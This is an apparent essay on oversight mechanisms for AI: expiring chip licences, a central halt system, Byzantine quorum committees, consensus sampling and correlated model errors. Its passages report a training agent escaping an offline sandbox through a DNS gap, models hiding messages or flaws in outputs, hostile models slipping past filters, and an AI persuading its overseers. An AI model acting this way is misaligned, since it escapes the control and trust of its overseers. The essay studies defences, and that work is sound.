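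The tradeoff is the same as for the office assistant, but over months instead of seconds. With a 90-day licence, a network failure of a few days would rarely stop a chip from working, but a smuggler could use the chip for up to 90 days. A licence for a fixed amount of computation would need a trusted counter instead of a trusted clock.

In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed a more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), which would be added to AI chips to support international agreements. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a separate "guarantee processor" on the device that would make claims, which other parties could verify, about what the chip has done and will do. An expiring licence needs a claim about future behaviour, because the issuer has to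 know in advance that the chip will stop.

Both ideas were still proposals in 2025. In April, Aarne and Petrie called flexHEGs a proposed technology, and in May, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* discussed offline licensing as a future option. US legislators have paid more attention to checking where chips are. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that a draft of the Chip Security Act did not specify how to verify a chip's location if someone had compromised its secure hardware, or what would happen to users who faked its signals.

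That gap matters even more for licensing. The office gate can sit on a machine that the manager controls, while a chip's owner has physical possession of it and plenty of time to attack its clock, counter or stored keys. Licensing also makes the issuer a target. Anyone who stole the issuer's signing key could license every chip, and anyone who blocked the issuer from sending licences could eventually shut down every chip that depended on them. The issuer could also shut down those chips deliberately by withholding licences. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* objects that such controls could let a third party remotely shut down other people's AI systems, and discusses the danger that someone might abuse this power.

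### OpenAI's central halt

OpenAI already uses a fail-closed system for its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the jobs running the company's research models and can stop any of them. Model output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Control Room works. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training and, if it finds a serious problem, sends the job's number to Control Room. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software running that model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if Control Room has marked the job as stopped. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software caches recent permissions. In effect, each job holds a short-lived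 permission, although OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software that runs the models refuses all requests until the system recovers. A model therefore could not escape oversight by disabling Control Room, but an attacker who disabled it could halt all of OpenAI's frontier research. The stop does not depend on the programs that individual researchers write. However, a program that a model has already started may keep running after the software refuses further output.

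The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives an order, which can be many minutes after a problem starts. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training environment that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A working 35-second halt after the acknowledgement would have ended the run less than 19 minutes after the behaviour began. Almost all of that time would have been spent detecting and confirming the problem, and a faster halt cannot shorten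 those steps.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers, according to the Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). TechSpot reported that the pause also covered running these models with tools, and that OpenAI would not resume training the model involved but planned to start a new run instead.

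The company has since adopted a similar default for training in general. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Under such a rule, training stops if the evidence is missing, much as the assistant stops if its renewal is missing. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI will halt training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard.

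Such requirements can delay a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains how the company manages risk from training to deployment. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has tightened its requirements for training, testing and release, and a model must pass a safety review before staff can use it outside research and another before public release. OpenAI had already delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quoted Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The delay therefore came from concerns about the model's behaviour, and not simply from the time lost in the pause.

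## Committees of overseers: how many votes to require

With an expiring permission, one approval program is still in charge, so anyone who takes over that program can keep the assistant running or shut it down. The firm could instead appoint a committee of n overseers and act only on orders signed by at least q of them, where q is the committee's quorum. Some members may be Byzantine, meaning they may behave in any way, including lying and colluding. The others are honest and follow the committee's rules. The firm has to choose q without knowing which members are honest.

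### A vote to approve or block an action

Suppose the committee votes on each large payment, and honest members approve exactly the payments they should. A bad payment goes through only if at least q members are Byzantine, so the committee stays safe with up to q − 1 of them. Byzantine members can also refuse to approve good payments. Good payments still go through if at least q honest members remain, so work continues with up to n − q Byzantine members. The two tolerances always have the same sum:

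(q − 1) + (n − q) = n − 1

Requiring one more vote lets the committee withstand one more Byzantine member trying to get a bad payment approved, but one fewer trying to block good payments.

The same arithmetic applies to a rule that lets any s members stop the assistant, because the assistant continues only while at least n − s + 1 members do not object. The two kinds of rule differ when honest members are absent, because an absence counts as a no if the assistant needs approvals and as a yes if it needs only a lack of objections.

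### Orders that must never conflict

The arithmetic changes if the committee can issue two orders that must never both be valid. Suppose the assistant runs on two machines that share its work but receive the committee's orders separately. If one gets a valid order to continue and the other a valid order to halt, the work may end up in a state that nobody chose.

Honest members sign at most one of the two orders, but a Byzantine member can sign both and send a different one to each machine. Two quorums of q members each, drawn from a committee of n, must share at least 2q − n members. If at least one of the shared members is honest, the two orders cannot both be valid. The committee is therefore safe with up to 2q − n − 1 Byzantine members. With one more, an attack can succeed if the Byzantine members sign both orders while half of the honest members sign "continue" and the other half sign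 "halt".

Progress is still possible with up to n − q Byzantine members, so now:

(2q − n − 1) + 2(n − q) = n − 1

The table shows how many Byzantine members a committee of seven can tolerate.

| Votes required | Approve or block: safety | Approve or block: progress | Conflicting orders: safety | Conflicting orders: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
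| 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Preventing conflicting orders takes a larger committee because honest members can unwittingly help the attacker. Every honest member opposes a bad payment, so the Byzantine members have to supply all q votes. But "continue" and "halt" may both be reasonable orders, and honest members who have heard different things may supply most of the votes for each. With a simple majority of four out of seven, a single Byzantine member can complete both quorums by voting for both orders if the honest members split three and three. To remain safe and still make progress with two Byzantine members, a committee needs five members if it only approves or blocks actions, and seven if it must also prevent conflicting orders.

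The progress figures depend on the honest members eventually voting the same way. If a quorum is five and all seven members are honest but split four to three, neither order is valid. The committee then needs further rounds of voting, as in the consensus protocol of Dwork and colleagues.

The firm could set different quorums for the two orders instead of relying on one program to count the votes. If "halt" needs three votes out of seven and "continue" needs six, any halt quorum and any continue quorum share at least 3 + 6 − 7 = 2 members, so one Byzantine member cannot make both orders valid. Even if four members were Byzantine, the other three could still halt the assistant, but any three members could also halt it needlessly.

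### The Byzantine generals

A committee of n members that must remain safe and keep making progress with up to f Byzantine members needs n > 3f. It cannot wait for more than n − f votes, because f members may never reply. Any two quorums of that size share at least n − 2f members, and this overlap must exceed f.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) proved the same bound in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* under different assumptions. In their model, messages always arrive on time but can't be signed, so anyone can lie about what someone else said. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard. Loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

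Suppose lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but lieutenant 2 reports hearing "retreat". If lieutenant 2 is lying, lieutenant 1 has to attack. If the commander is the traitor and sent different orders, lieutenant 1 has received the same messages and will also attack. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 will retreat, so two loyal lieutenants break the rule that they act together. Three generals therefore cannot cope with one traitor among them.

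The result extends to larger groups, so 3f generals cannot cope with f traitors. If they could, three generals could each play the parts of f generals and so cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments about such problems are often wrong, and they refer readers to a rigorous proof.

Four generals can reach agreement even if one is a traitor. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, the two loyal lieutenants still have a majority for the true order. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants have the same three reports and so reach the same decision. Handling more traitors takes many more messages, and with two traitors among seven generals, the method needs 156 to deliver one order.

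Signatures remove this limit if messages always arrive on time, because a lieutenant can no longer forge an order from the commander. But the limit still holds if messages may be arbitrarily late, since the quorum argument requires n > 3f even when members sign their votes.

Tolerating an absent member takes fewer extra members than tolerating a Byzantine one, because an absent member never signs two orders. If c members may be absent as well as f Byzantine, the quorum can be at most n − f − c, and the overlap must still exceed f, so n must be at least 3f + 2c + 1. With one member of each kind, the committee needs six members. *Orcaella* (2026) counts absences the same way, but its protocol needs 5f + 3c + 1 members, or nine in this case. When a new leader takes over, the reports of q members must show which order an earlier quorum signed, even if some of those reports are false.

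### Setting safety and progress separately

Other research confirms both sums. Neu, Sridhar and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum*, require a quorum to satisfy

(n + S)/2 < q ≤ n − L

where S and L are the numbers of Byzantine members that safety and progress must tolerate. A suitable q exists only if S + 2L < n. For seven members with S = 4 and L = 1, the rule gives q = 6, as in the table. Hirt, Kastrati and Liu-Zhang (2021), in *Multi-Threshold Asynchronous Reliable Broadcast and Consensus*, find the same limit for broadcasting a message without signatures when delays are unlimited. Momose and Ren (2021), in *Multi-Threshold Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, show that it applies even if the committee has to make progress only when messages are on time, as long as safety must hold when they are late.

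If messages always arrive on time, Momose and Ren give the less demanding limit S + L < n for results that anyone can verify. Sridhar, Tas and colleagues prove a matching limit in *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right* for recipients who only listen to the committee and never talk to one another. If the committee can make progress without L of its members, the other n − L can issue valid orders by themselves. If those n − L are all Byzantine, they can simulate two separate honest committees, one for each of two recipients, and send the recipients conflicting orders.

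Recipients that exchange messages can do much better. In a method that Sridhar and colleagues call freezing, each machine that receives a valid order forwards it to the others and waits for the longest time a message can take to arrive. It then carries out the order only if it has received no conflicting order. If one machine acts at noon, every other machine has received its order by then and will not carry out a conflicting one. The machines therefore never carry out conflicting orders, even if the whole committee is Byzantine. With a suitable voting protocol, work also continues as long as fewer than half the members are Byzantine. But freezing only keeps the machines consistent. A Byzantine quorum can still issue a single bad order, which every machine will carry out.

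The right balance may also depend on the decision. Neu and colleagues let each recipient choose how many votes to wait for, so a bank could act on five votes out of seven for an ordinary payment but wait for all seven before acting on a very large one. They suggest that users who make large transfers may prefer more safety, because downtime may harm them less than a conflict, and people can restore progress fairly easily by removing the members who are blocking it. Other users may prefer to protect progress. The extra round of voting added about four and a quarter minutes to each confirmation on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

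### Finding out who signed both orders

If two conflicting orders are both valid, anyone can compare the signatures and find at least 2q − n members who signed both. With a quorum of five out of seven, that is at least three members. Honest members never sign both, so the evidence cannot incriminate them. Neu, Tas and Tse (2021), in *The Availability-Accountability Dilemma and its Resolution via Accountability Gadgets*, call this accountable safety. Identifying the rule-breakers does not undo the harm, but the prospect of being caught may deter members, and cryptocurrency networks can confiscate rule-breakers' deposits.

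This kind of accountability is limited in AI oversight. A member who approves a dangerous action once has not contradicted themselves, so the signatures alone cannot show whether the approval was corrupt or mistaken. They also cannot show that a member whose vote is missing was trying to block the work, since the vote may have been lost.

Accountability also conflicts with availability. Neu, Tas and Tse proved that if honest members may go offline at any time, no protocol can guarantee both progress and the identification of even a small share of the culprits after a conflict. A committee that must keep working however few members are online cannot require a fixed number of votes. Suppose four of the seven members are Byzantine and pretend to be offline while the three honest members order a halt. The four then produce an order to continue and claim the other three were offline. Nobody has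 signed both orders, so an outside judge cannot tell which group broke the rules.

Their solution is to keep two records. The first grows with the votes of whoever is online, and is reliable if messages are on time and fewer than half of those online are Byzantine. The second contains only the part of the first that at least two thirds of all the members have confirmed, and any conflict in it identifies at least a third of the members as having broken the rules. In a test with 4,100 voting programs, the first record kept growing and the second kept catching up, even with a quarter of the programs hostile. A coffee shop might rely on the first record, because it would rather have a few payments reversed than stop serving, while a car dealer might wait for the second. An AI assistant could use the first for reversible actions and the second for irreversible ones.

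### Approval rules for model weights and releases

AI companies already use small quorums. In May 2025, Anthropic listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and someone who stole them could use the model without the company's safeguards. The EU AI Act's rule on biometric identification also requires two people to agree.

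In a vote to approve or block, requiring two approvals (q = 2) protects against one Byzantine person, however many people are eligible to approve. Adding eligible approvers makes it easier to get work done but also makes it more likely that at least two are Byzantine. If each has an independent 1% chance of being Byzantine, the chance that at least two are is 0.01% with two approvers, 0.4% with ten and 8.9% with fifty. An attacker who steals two approvers' credentials also defeats the rule, even if everyone is honest.

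An Illinois law may encourage more such rules. From 1 January 2027, it will require large developers to protect their model weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. Requiring two approvals is one way to help do this.

A quorum can span organisations when an outside body must also approve a decision. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, describes a US government system that works like licensing. If a release needs both the developer's and the government's approval, the rule is two out of two, and either can hold it up indefinitely. As of October 2026, the government had not published the framework, and it was unclear which models were covered.

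### Honest members who make mistakes

Honest overseers sometimes approve bad actions, but the quorum formulas assume they never do. Suppose an action needs five of seven votes. Each honest member approves 20% of violations and rejects 10% of permitted actions, and their mistakes are independent. The Byzantine members approve every violation and reject every permitted action.

| Byzantine members | Violations that pass | Permitted actions blocked |
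|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 11.4% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 18.1% | 100% |
| 4 | 48.8% | 100% |

According to the formulas, no violation should pass with four Byzantine members, and no permitted action should be blocked with two. Mistakes turn these sharp limits into a gradual decline. The committee still does much better than a single member if few are Byzantine, but only because the mistakes are independent. If every member misses the same 20% of violations, the committee misses 20% too, even if it requires a unanimous vote. (The evidence on how often AI models make the same mistakes is a separate matter.)

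Members may also fail together because they depend on the same organisation. Neu and colleagues report that in June 2023 one organisation, Lido, controlled more than a third of Ethereum's voters, which raised concerns that a single malfunction or deception could exceed the network's limit. Suppose three firms supply the seven members of a committee, in groups of three, two and two, and any one firm might be compromised. Like three generals with one traitor, the committee then cannot guarantee both progress and freedom from conflicting orders when messages may be late. With four firms supplying groups of two, two, two and one, a quorum of five would be enough. For votes that only approve or block, three firms are enough with a quorum of four.

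Lamport and colleagues also assume that a few traitors can change a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and that neither decision is bad in that case. The second assumption is doubtful for AI. If honest experts are evenly divided over whether a model is dangerous, one side is wrong, and releasing the model may do far more harm than delaying it. The committee could require more votes to release a model than to delay it, though this would delay some harmless models.

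An AI system that can talk to its overseers may persuade honest ones to approve something dangerous. The firm can count persuaded members as Byzantine, but the mathematics does not determine how many members the AI might persuade. Suppose each attempt has an independent 10% chance of persuading a member, and persuaded members stay persuaded. After one attempt on each of the seven members, the chance that at least five have been persuaded is about 0.02%. After ten attempts on each, it is 54%. The committee can reduce this risk by limiting repeated requests and, like Anthropic's gate for Claude Code, by judging proposed actions without reading the AI's arguments for them.

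## Combining several AI models so that a bad minority does little harm

A committee can vote on a payment because the answer is yes or no. If the manager asks several AI models for a script, each will probably write a different one, so there would be no majority to follow, and one of the models may have been sabotaged. The models could review one another's scripts, but Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) point out in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* that reviewers may find nothing, because a model can hide a message in an image, or a security flaw in a long program, so well that no practical inspection reveals it.

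Their method relies on probabilities instead. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each token in a text gives the probability that it would write that text. A model that hides a message in its output assigns that output a much higher probability than the other models do.

### How consensus sampling works

Suppose there are k models and at least s of them are safe, but nobody knows which. The designer also chooses R, the maximum number of tries. The algorithm has four steps:

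1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write a draft.
2. Have every model calculate its probability of writing that draft.
3. Accept the draft with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If the draft is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

In this invented example, there are three models, s is 2, and model C is the saboteur.

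| Draft | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average of all three | Average of the lowest two | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean script 1 | 60% | 46% | 14% | 40% | 30% | 75% |
| Clean script 2 | 38% | 52% | 0% | 30% | 19% | 63% |
| Sabotaged script | 2% | 2% | 86% | 30% | 2% | 7% |

A firm that picked a model at random and used its draft would get the sabotaged script 30% of the time. With consensus sampling, a single round returns the sabotaged script 2% of the time, a clean script 49% of the time, and nothing 49% of the time. Over five rounds, the firm has a 3.8% chance of getting the sabotaged script and a 2.8% chance of getting no script.

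### Why the risk is limited

For a draft y, let f(y) be the average probability over all k models and g(y) the average of the s lowest. A round produces y as its draft with probability f(y) and then accepts it with probability g(y)/f(y). The chance that a round returns y is therefore

f(y) × g(y)/f(y) = g(y)

Let U be the set of unsafe outputs. Nobody has to know what is in it. Take the s models that are least likely to write something in U, and let ε be their average probability of doing so. For any y, the s lowest probabilities cannot average more than the probabilities those s models give it. Adding this up over every y in U shows that a round returns something unsafe with probability at most ε. Over R rounds, the probability is at most

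R × ε

This limit holds however the other k − s models behave. In the example, ε is 2%, so the limit for five rounds is 10%, well above the true figure of 3.8%. The limit is useful only if the safe models' risk is far below 1/R.

Kalai and colleagues also limit how much information a bad model can leak. The algorithm's output is the same as if the safe models wrote R drafts and the bad models could only choose which draft to return, or return none. These R + 1 choices can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits. With R = 50, this is 5.7 bits, so leaking a 67-bit number would take at least 12 answers. The limit applies to each answer separately, so an assistant that answers thousands of requests could still leak a lot.

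### How often it abstains

Let Z be the sum of g(y) over all possible outputs, which is the chance that a round returns anything at all. Z is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if no output has a positive probability among its s lowest. All R rounds fail with probability

(1 − Z)^R

The last column of the table gives the exact worst case, (1 − (1 − Z)^R)/Z, which follows from the same proof.

| Agreement Z | Tries R | Abstains | Proven limit on risk | Exact worst case |
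|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 35% | 10ε | 6.5ε |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.5% | 50ε | 9.9ε |
| 0.001 | 50 | 95% | 50ε | 49ε |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 5% | 3,000ε | 950ε |

With Z = 0.1, raising R from 10 to 50 nearly eliminates abstention. The proven limit rises fivefold, but the worst case rises by only about 50%. A designer who doesn't know Z can rely only on the proven limit. With Z = 0.001, no setting works well, because the algorithm either abstains almost every time or permits hundreds of times the safe models' risk.

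No other way of combining the same models has a better tradeoff between abstention and worst-case risk than consensus sampling. With unlimited tries, consensus sampling never abstains and returns each output y with probability g(y)/Z. Any other method that never abstains must give some y a higher probability, since the probabilities add up to 1 in both cases. If that y is the only unsafe output and the s models least likely to write it are the safe ones, the other method's risk is more than 1/Z times theirs, a level that consensus sampling never exceeds. Abstaining part of the time reduces the risk in proportion, so the comparison also holds for methods that abstain. An overseer who can recognise some of the unsafe outputs can do better by filtering them out.

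The choice of s is also a tradeoff. The risk limit holds with up to k − s bad models. But s or more bad models can block everything the safe models would write by giving it zero probability. With at most s − 1 bad models, the safe ones can get answers through if their outputs overlap. The two tolerances, k − s and s − 1, add up to k − 1, as in a committee's vote to approve or block a payment.

### Honest models that write differently

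Two safe models overlap if they would write the same texts with similar probabilities. The overlap is the sum, over all texts, of the lower of the two models' probabilities. If two of three models are safe, Z is at least half the overlap of the safe pair.

For long texts, the overlap can be tiny even if both models are excellent. Suppose a document involves 1,000 choices between two equally good wordings, and that one model chooses the first wording 50% of the time and the other 60% of the time, independently at each choice. Their overlap is then about 0.14%. If a third model gives zero probability to everything they write, Z is about 0.0007, and 50 tries end in abstention 97% of the time. Real models may overlap more, because a model that starts with one convention tends to stick to it. But Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found very little overlap even between models trained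 by the same method, and they call this a crucial limitation.

They suggest having a small, trusted model write the answer using short hints from the large ones, so that the candidate texts all come from similar distributions. The method also suits short answers with few possibilities, such as "yes" or "no", or a chemical formula.

Their image experiment avoided the overlap problem. For each of 30 prompts, two sources were ordinary runs of the image model Janus-Pro-7B, and a third hid a made-up 20-digit card number in its pictures. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 of the third source's images, though they looked normal. Picking a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one in 30 attempts, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one try to 0% with four.

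Since the two ordinary sources were the same model, their overlap was perfect and Z was 1/2. The formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6% for one to four tries. The results are consistent with these rates, given the small sample. The hidden-message source was also easy to catch, because it gave its own image a probability of 1. The experiment confirms that the algorithm works as designed but does not show how often independently trained models would agree.

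### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a successor, Reliable Consensus Sampling, that never abstains. The paper takes its definitions of safety and liveness from distributed computing. For a group of n models, safety means that the group's risk is at most n times the average risk of the safe models, plus a negligible amount. Liveness means that a usable answer always remains possible, though it may be risky.

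The new algorithm keeps every rejected draft. If all R tries fail, it shortlists up to s drafts with the highest chances of acceptance. For each of these, it adds up the n − s highest probabilities that any models gave it, and it returns the draft with the largest sum. Its risk is at most

R × ε + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

where ρ is the chance that this fallback returns something unsafe.

The proof treats the second term as negligible because Z is above zero and R grows with a security parameter. This works if Z stays fixed while R grows, but not for every positive Z. If Z equals 1/R, the algorithm uses the fallback about 37% of the time however large R is. With Z = 0.001 and R = 50, it does so 95% of the time, and the proof gives no limit on ρ. The safety definition also requires R to be no larger than n, so seven models allow at most seven tries, and with Z = 0.1 all seven fail 48% of the time. The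 algorithm answers in exactly the cases where the original would have abstained for lack of agreement, so its safety guarantee is strong only if those cases are rare.

The reported experiments simulated groups of models 8,000 times, using probabilities based on the outputs of small Qwen models. The table shows the source of the final answer, averaged over the group sizes tested. Each share for unsafe models is 100% minus the other two figures.

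| | Original, safe majority | Reliable, safe majority | Original, bad models collude | Reliable, bad models collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from a safe model | 20.4% | 82.9% | 1.5% | 67.9% |
| Answer from an unsafe model | 7.8% | 17.1% | 15.6% | 32.1% |
| No answer | 71.8% | 0% | 83.0% | 0% |

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* presents these results as a roughly fivefold increase in safety, but it measures safety by the first row, which also falls whenever the algorithm abstains. The successor gave many more answers from safe models and about twice as many from unsafe ones. These figures do not measure harm directly, because an answer from an unsafe model may be harmless. A firm that can check and correct its scripts might prefer the successor, while one that fears a single hidden flaw should prefer the original. A variant tosses a coin after R failures to choose between abstaining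 and using the fallback, with results in between.

### Models that talk until they agree

Models can also exchange messages until they settle on one answer. But the small models that Berdoz and colleagues tested often failed to agree on a number, even when none was hostile. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen.

The researchers also added one to four hostile models to a group of eight honest ones. Even one sharply reduced the success rate, but the honest models rarely settled on an invalid number. Most failed runs reached the time limit without a decision, so the hostile models damaged liveness far more than safety. They were also weaker than Byzantine participants, because each had to send the same message to everyone. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun with frontier models.

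*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* reports a simple fix, tested on a model with 3 billion parameters. Before each honest model makes its next proposal, an ordinary program removes the B highest and B lowest numbers that model has received, where B is the number of hostile models. With 15 honest models and two hostile ones, the share of runs that ended in agreement rose from 10% to 100%. With four hostile ones, it rose from 30% to 100%. Each figure comes from only ten runs. Removing six numbers from each end also worked every time with four, two or no hostile models, so the number removed did not have to match the number of hostile models exactly.

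The hostile models in this test pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes numbers. An attacker who proposed numbers within the honest range could get past it.

The filter can also hide a correct warning from an overseer, and a test without right answers cannot reveal this. Suppose seven models rate the risk of a payment from 0 to 100, and the ratings are 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 95. Removing the highest and lowest ratings makes agreement easy, but it discards the 95, which may have come from the only model that noticed fraud.

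### Replicated modules

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose applying Byzantine agreement to the AI system itself. Instead of one model, 3f + 1 modules receive the same input and propose an action, and the system acts only if a quorum agrees. Tolerating one faulty module therefore takes about four times the computing power. If the modules produce explanations or plans that are hard to compare, the designer can reduce them to a short list of actions, or have one module propose an action and the others check it.

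deVadoss and Artzt give the example of a self-driving car in which five modules classify an object on the road. Four classify it as a plastic bag and one as a person, so the car drives on. They present this as a benefit, because the majority vote prevents a single faulty module from stopping the car. But if the fifth module is right, the car hits a person. Letting any one module apply the brakes would avoid this, but the car would stop needlessly much more often. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge this tradeoff, and suggest requiring unanimity for very sensitive actions and a majority for routine ones.

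The most serious objection is that the modules may make the same mistakes. When four modules are each wrong 5% of the time, two or more are wrong at once 1.4% of the time if their errors are independent, but 5% of the time if they always fail together.

deVadoss and Artzt concede that their guarantee is void if one design flaw affects more than f modules, and they recommend modules with different designs and training data. They cite the Space Shuttle, which had four computers running the same software and a fifth with independently written software as a backup.

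### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers had relied on independently written software for years before anyone rigorously tested whether it fails independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two universities wrote the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. In a million random tests, 23 of the 27 versions were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed on the same test much more often than chance would predict, and on some tests eight failed at once. The students gave similar answers when asked which parts of the task were hardest.

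Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents wrote in three programming languages. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million tests, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many made the same geometrical mistake. The task called for the smallest circle containing three points, but they calculated the circle passing through all three, which can be larger. Using a different agent or programming language often made no difference.

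Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failed tests from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 tests. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting therefore worked well against an isolated bad program, but much less well against a mistake that several programs shared.

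*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss. Groups of three AI-written programs achieved 43% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have given, and groups of five achieved 44%. When the same model wrote every program, the figure was below 30%.

### How many votes a panel of models is worth

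Panels of models that judge text have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine models on a panel were wrong on 5.1% of the items, so even a unanimous verdict could not be trusted completely. If errors were independent, that should have happened on fewer than one item in the whole test. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that a panel of n is worth, where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors:

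n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

With n = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, because this number can never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes alone were not enough to tell which one.

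*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) also points out that if all the models are wrong together on a share β of the questions, no method that selects one of their answers can be right on more than 1 − β. Across 67 frontier models, β was close to zero on multiple-choice tests but clearly above zero on open-ended mathematics and programming. Estimates based on the correlation between pairs of models were far below the actual β, so an overseer who measures only pairs may be too optimistic about the whole panel.

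For consensus sampling to work, the safe models must overlap on good outputs, or the algorithm abstains, but they must not share bad ones. Both conditions can hold in principle, though training models on similar data to increase their overlap could also give them the same flaws. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger) in more than k − s models, while one jailbreak often works on many.

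### Choosing models from different developers

An obvious remedy is to take the models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models from five families. They measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims and the correlation between their errors is ρ, that happens for a share

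p² + ρp(1 − p)

With simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity, using two model families instead of one reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The small benefit follows from the formula. If both models accept 10% of false claims, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of false claims that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each model's error rate to 7% lowers that share to 2.8%. An overseer may therefore gain more from an accurate second model than from one that is merely different.

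Gorbett and colleagues also show how to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The overseer asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must both be wrong about one of them. The share of claim pairs for which this happens is a lower limit on the rate of shared errors. The test misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so models that never contradict themselves may still share many errors.
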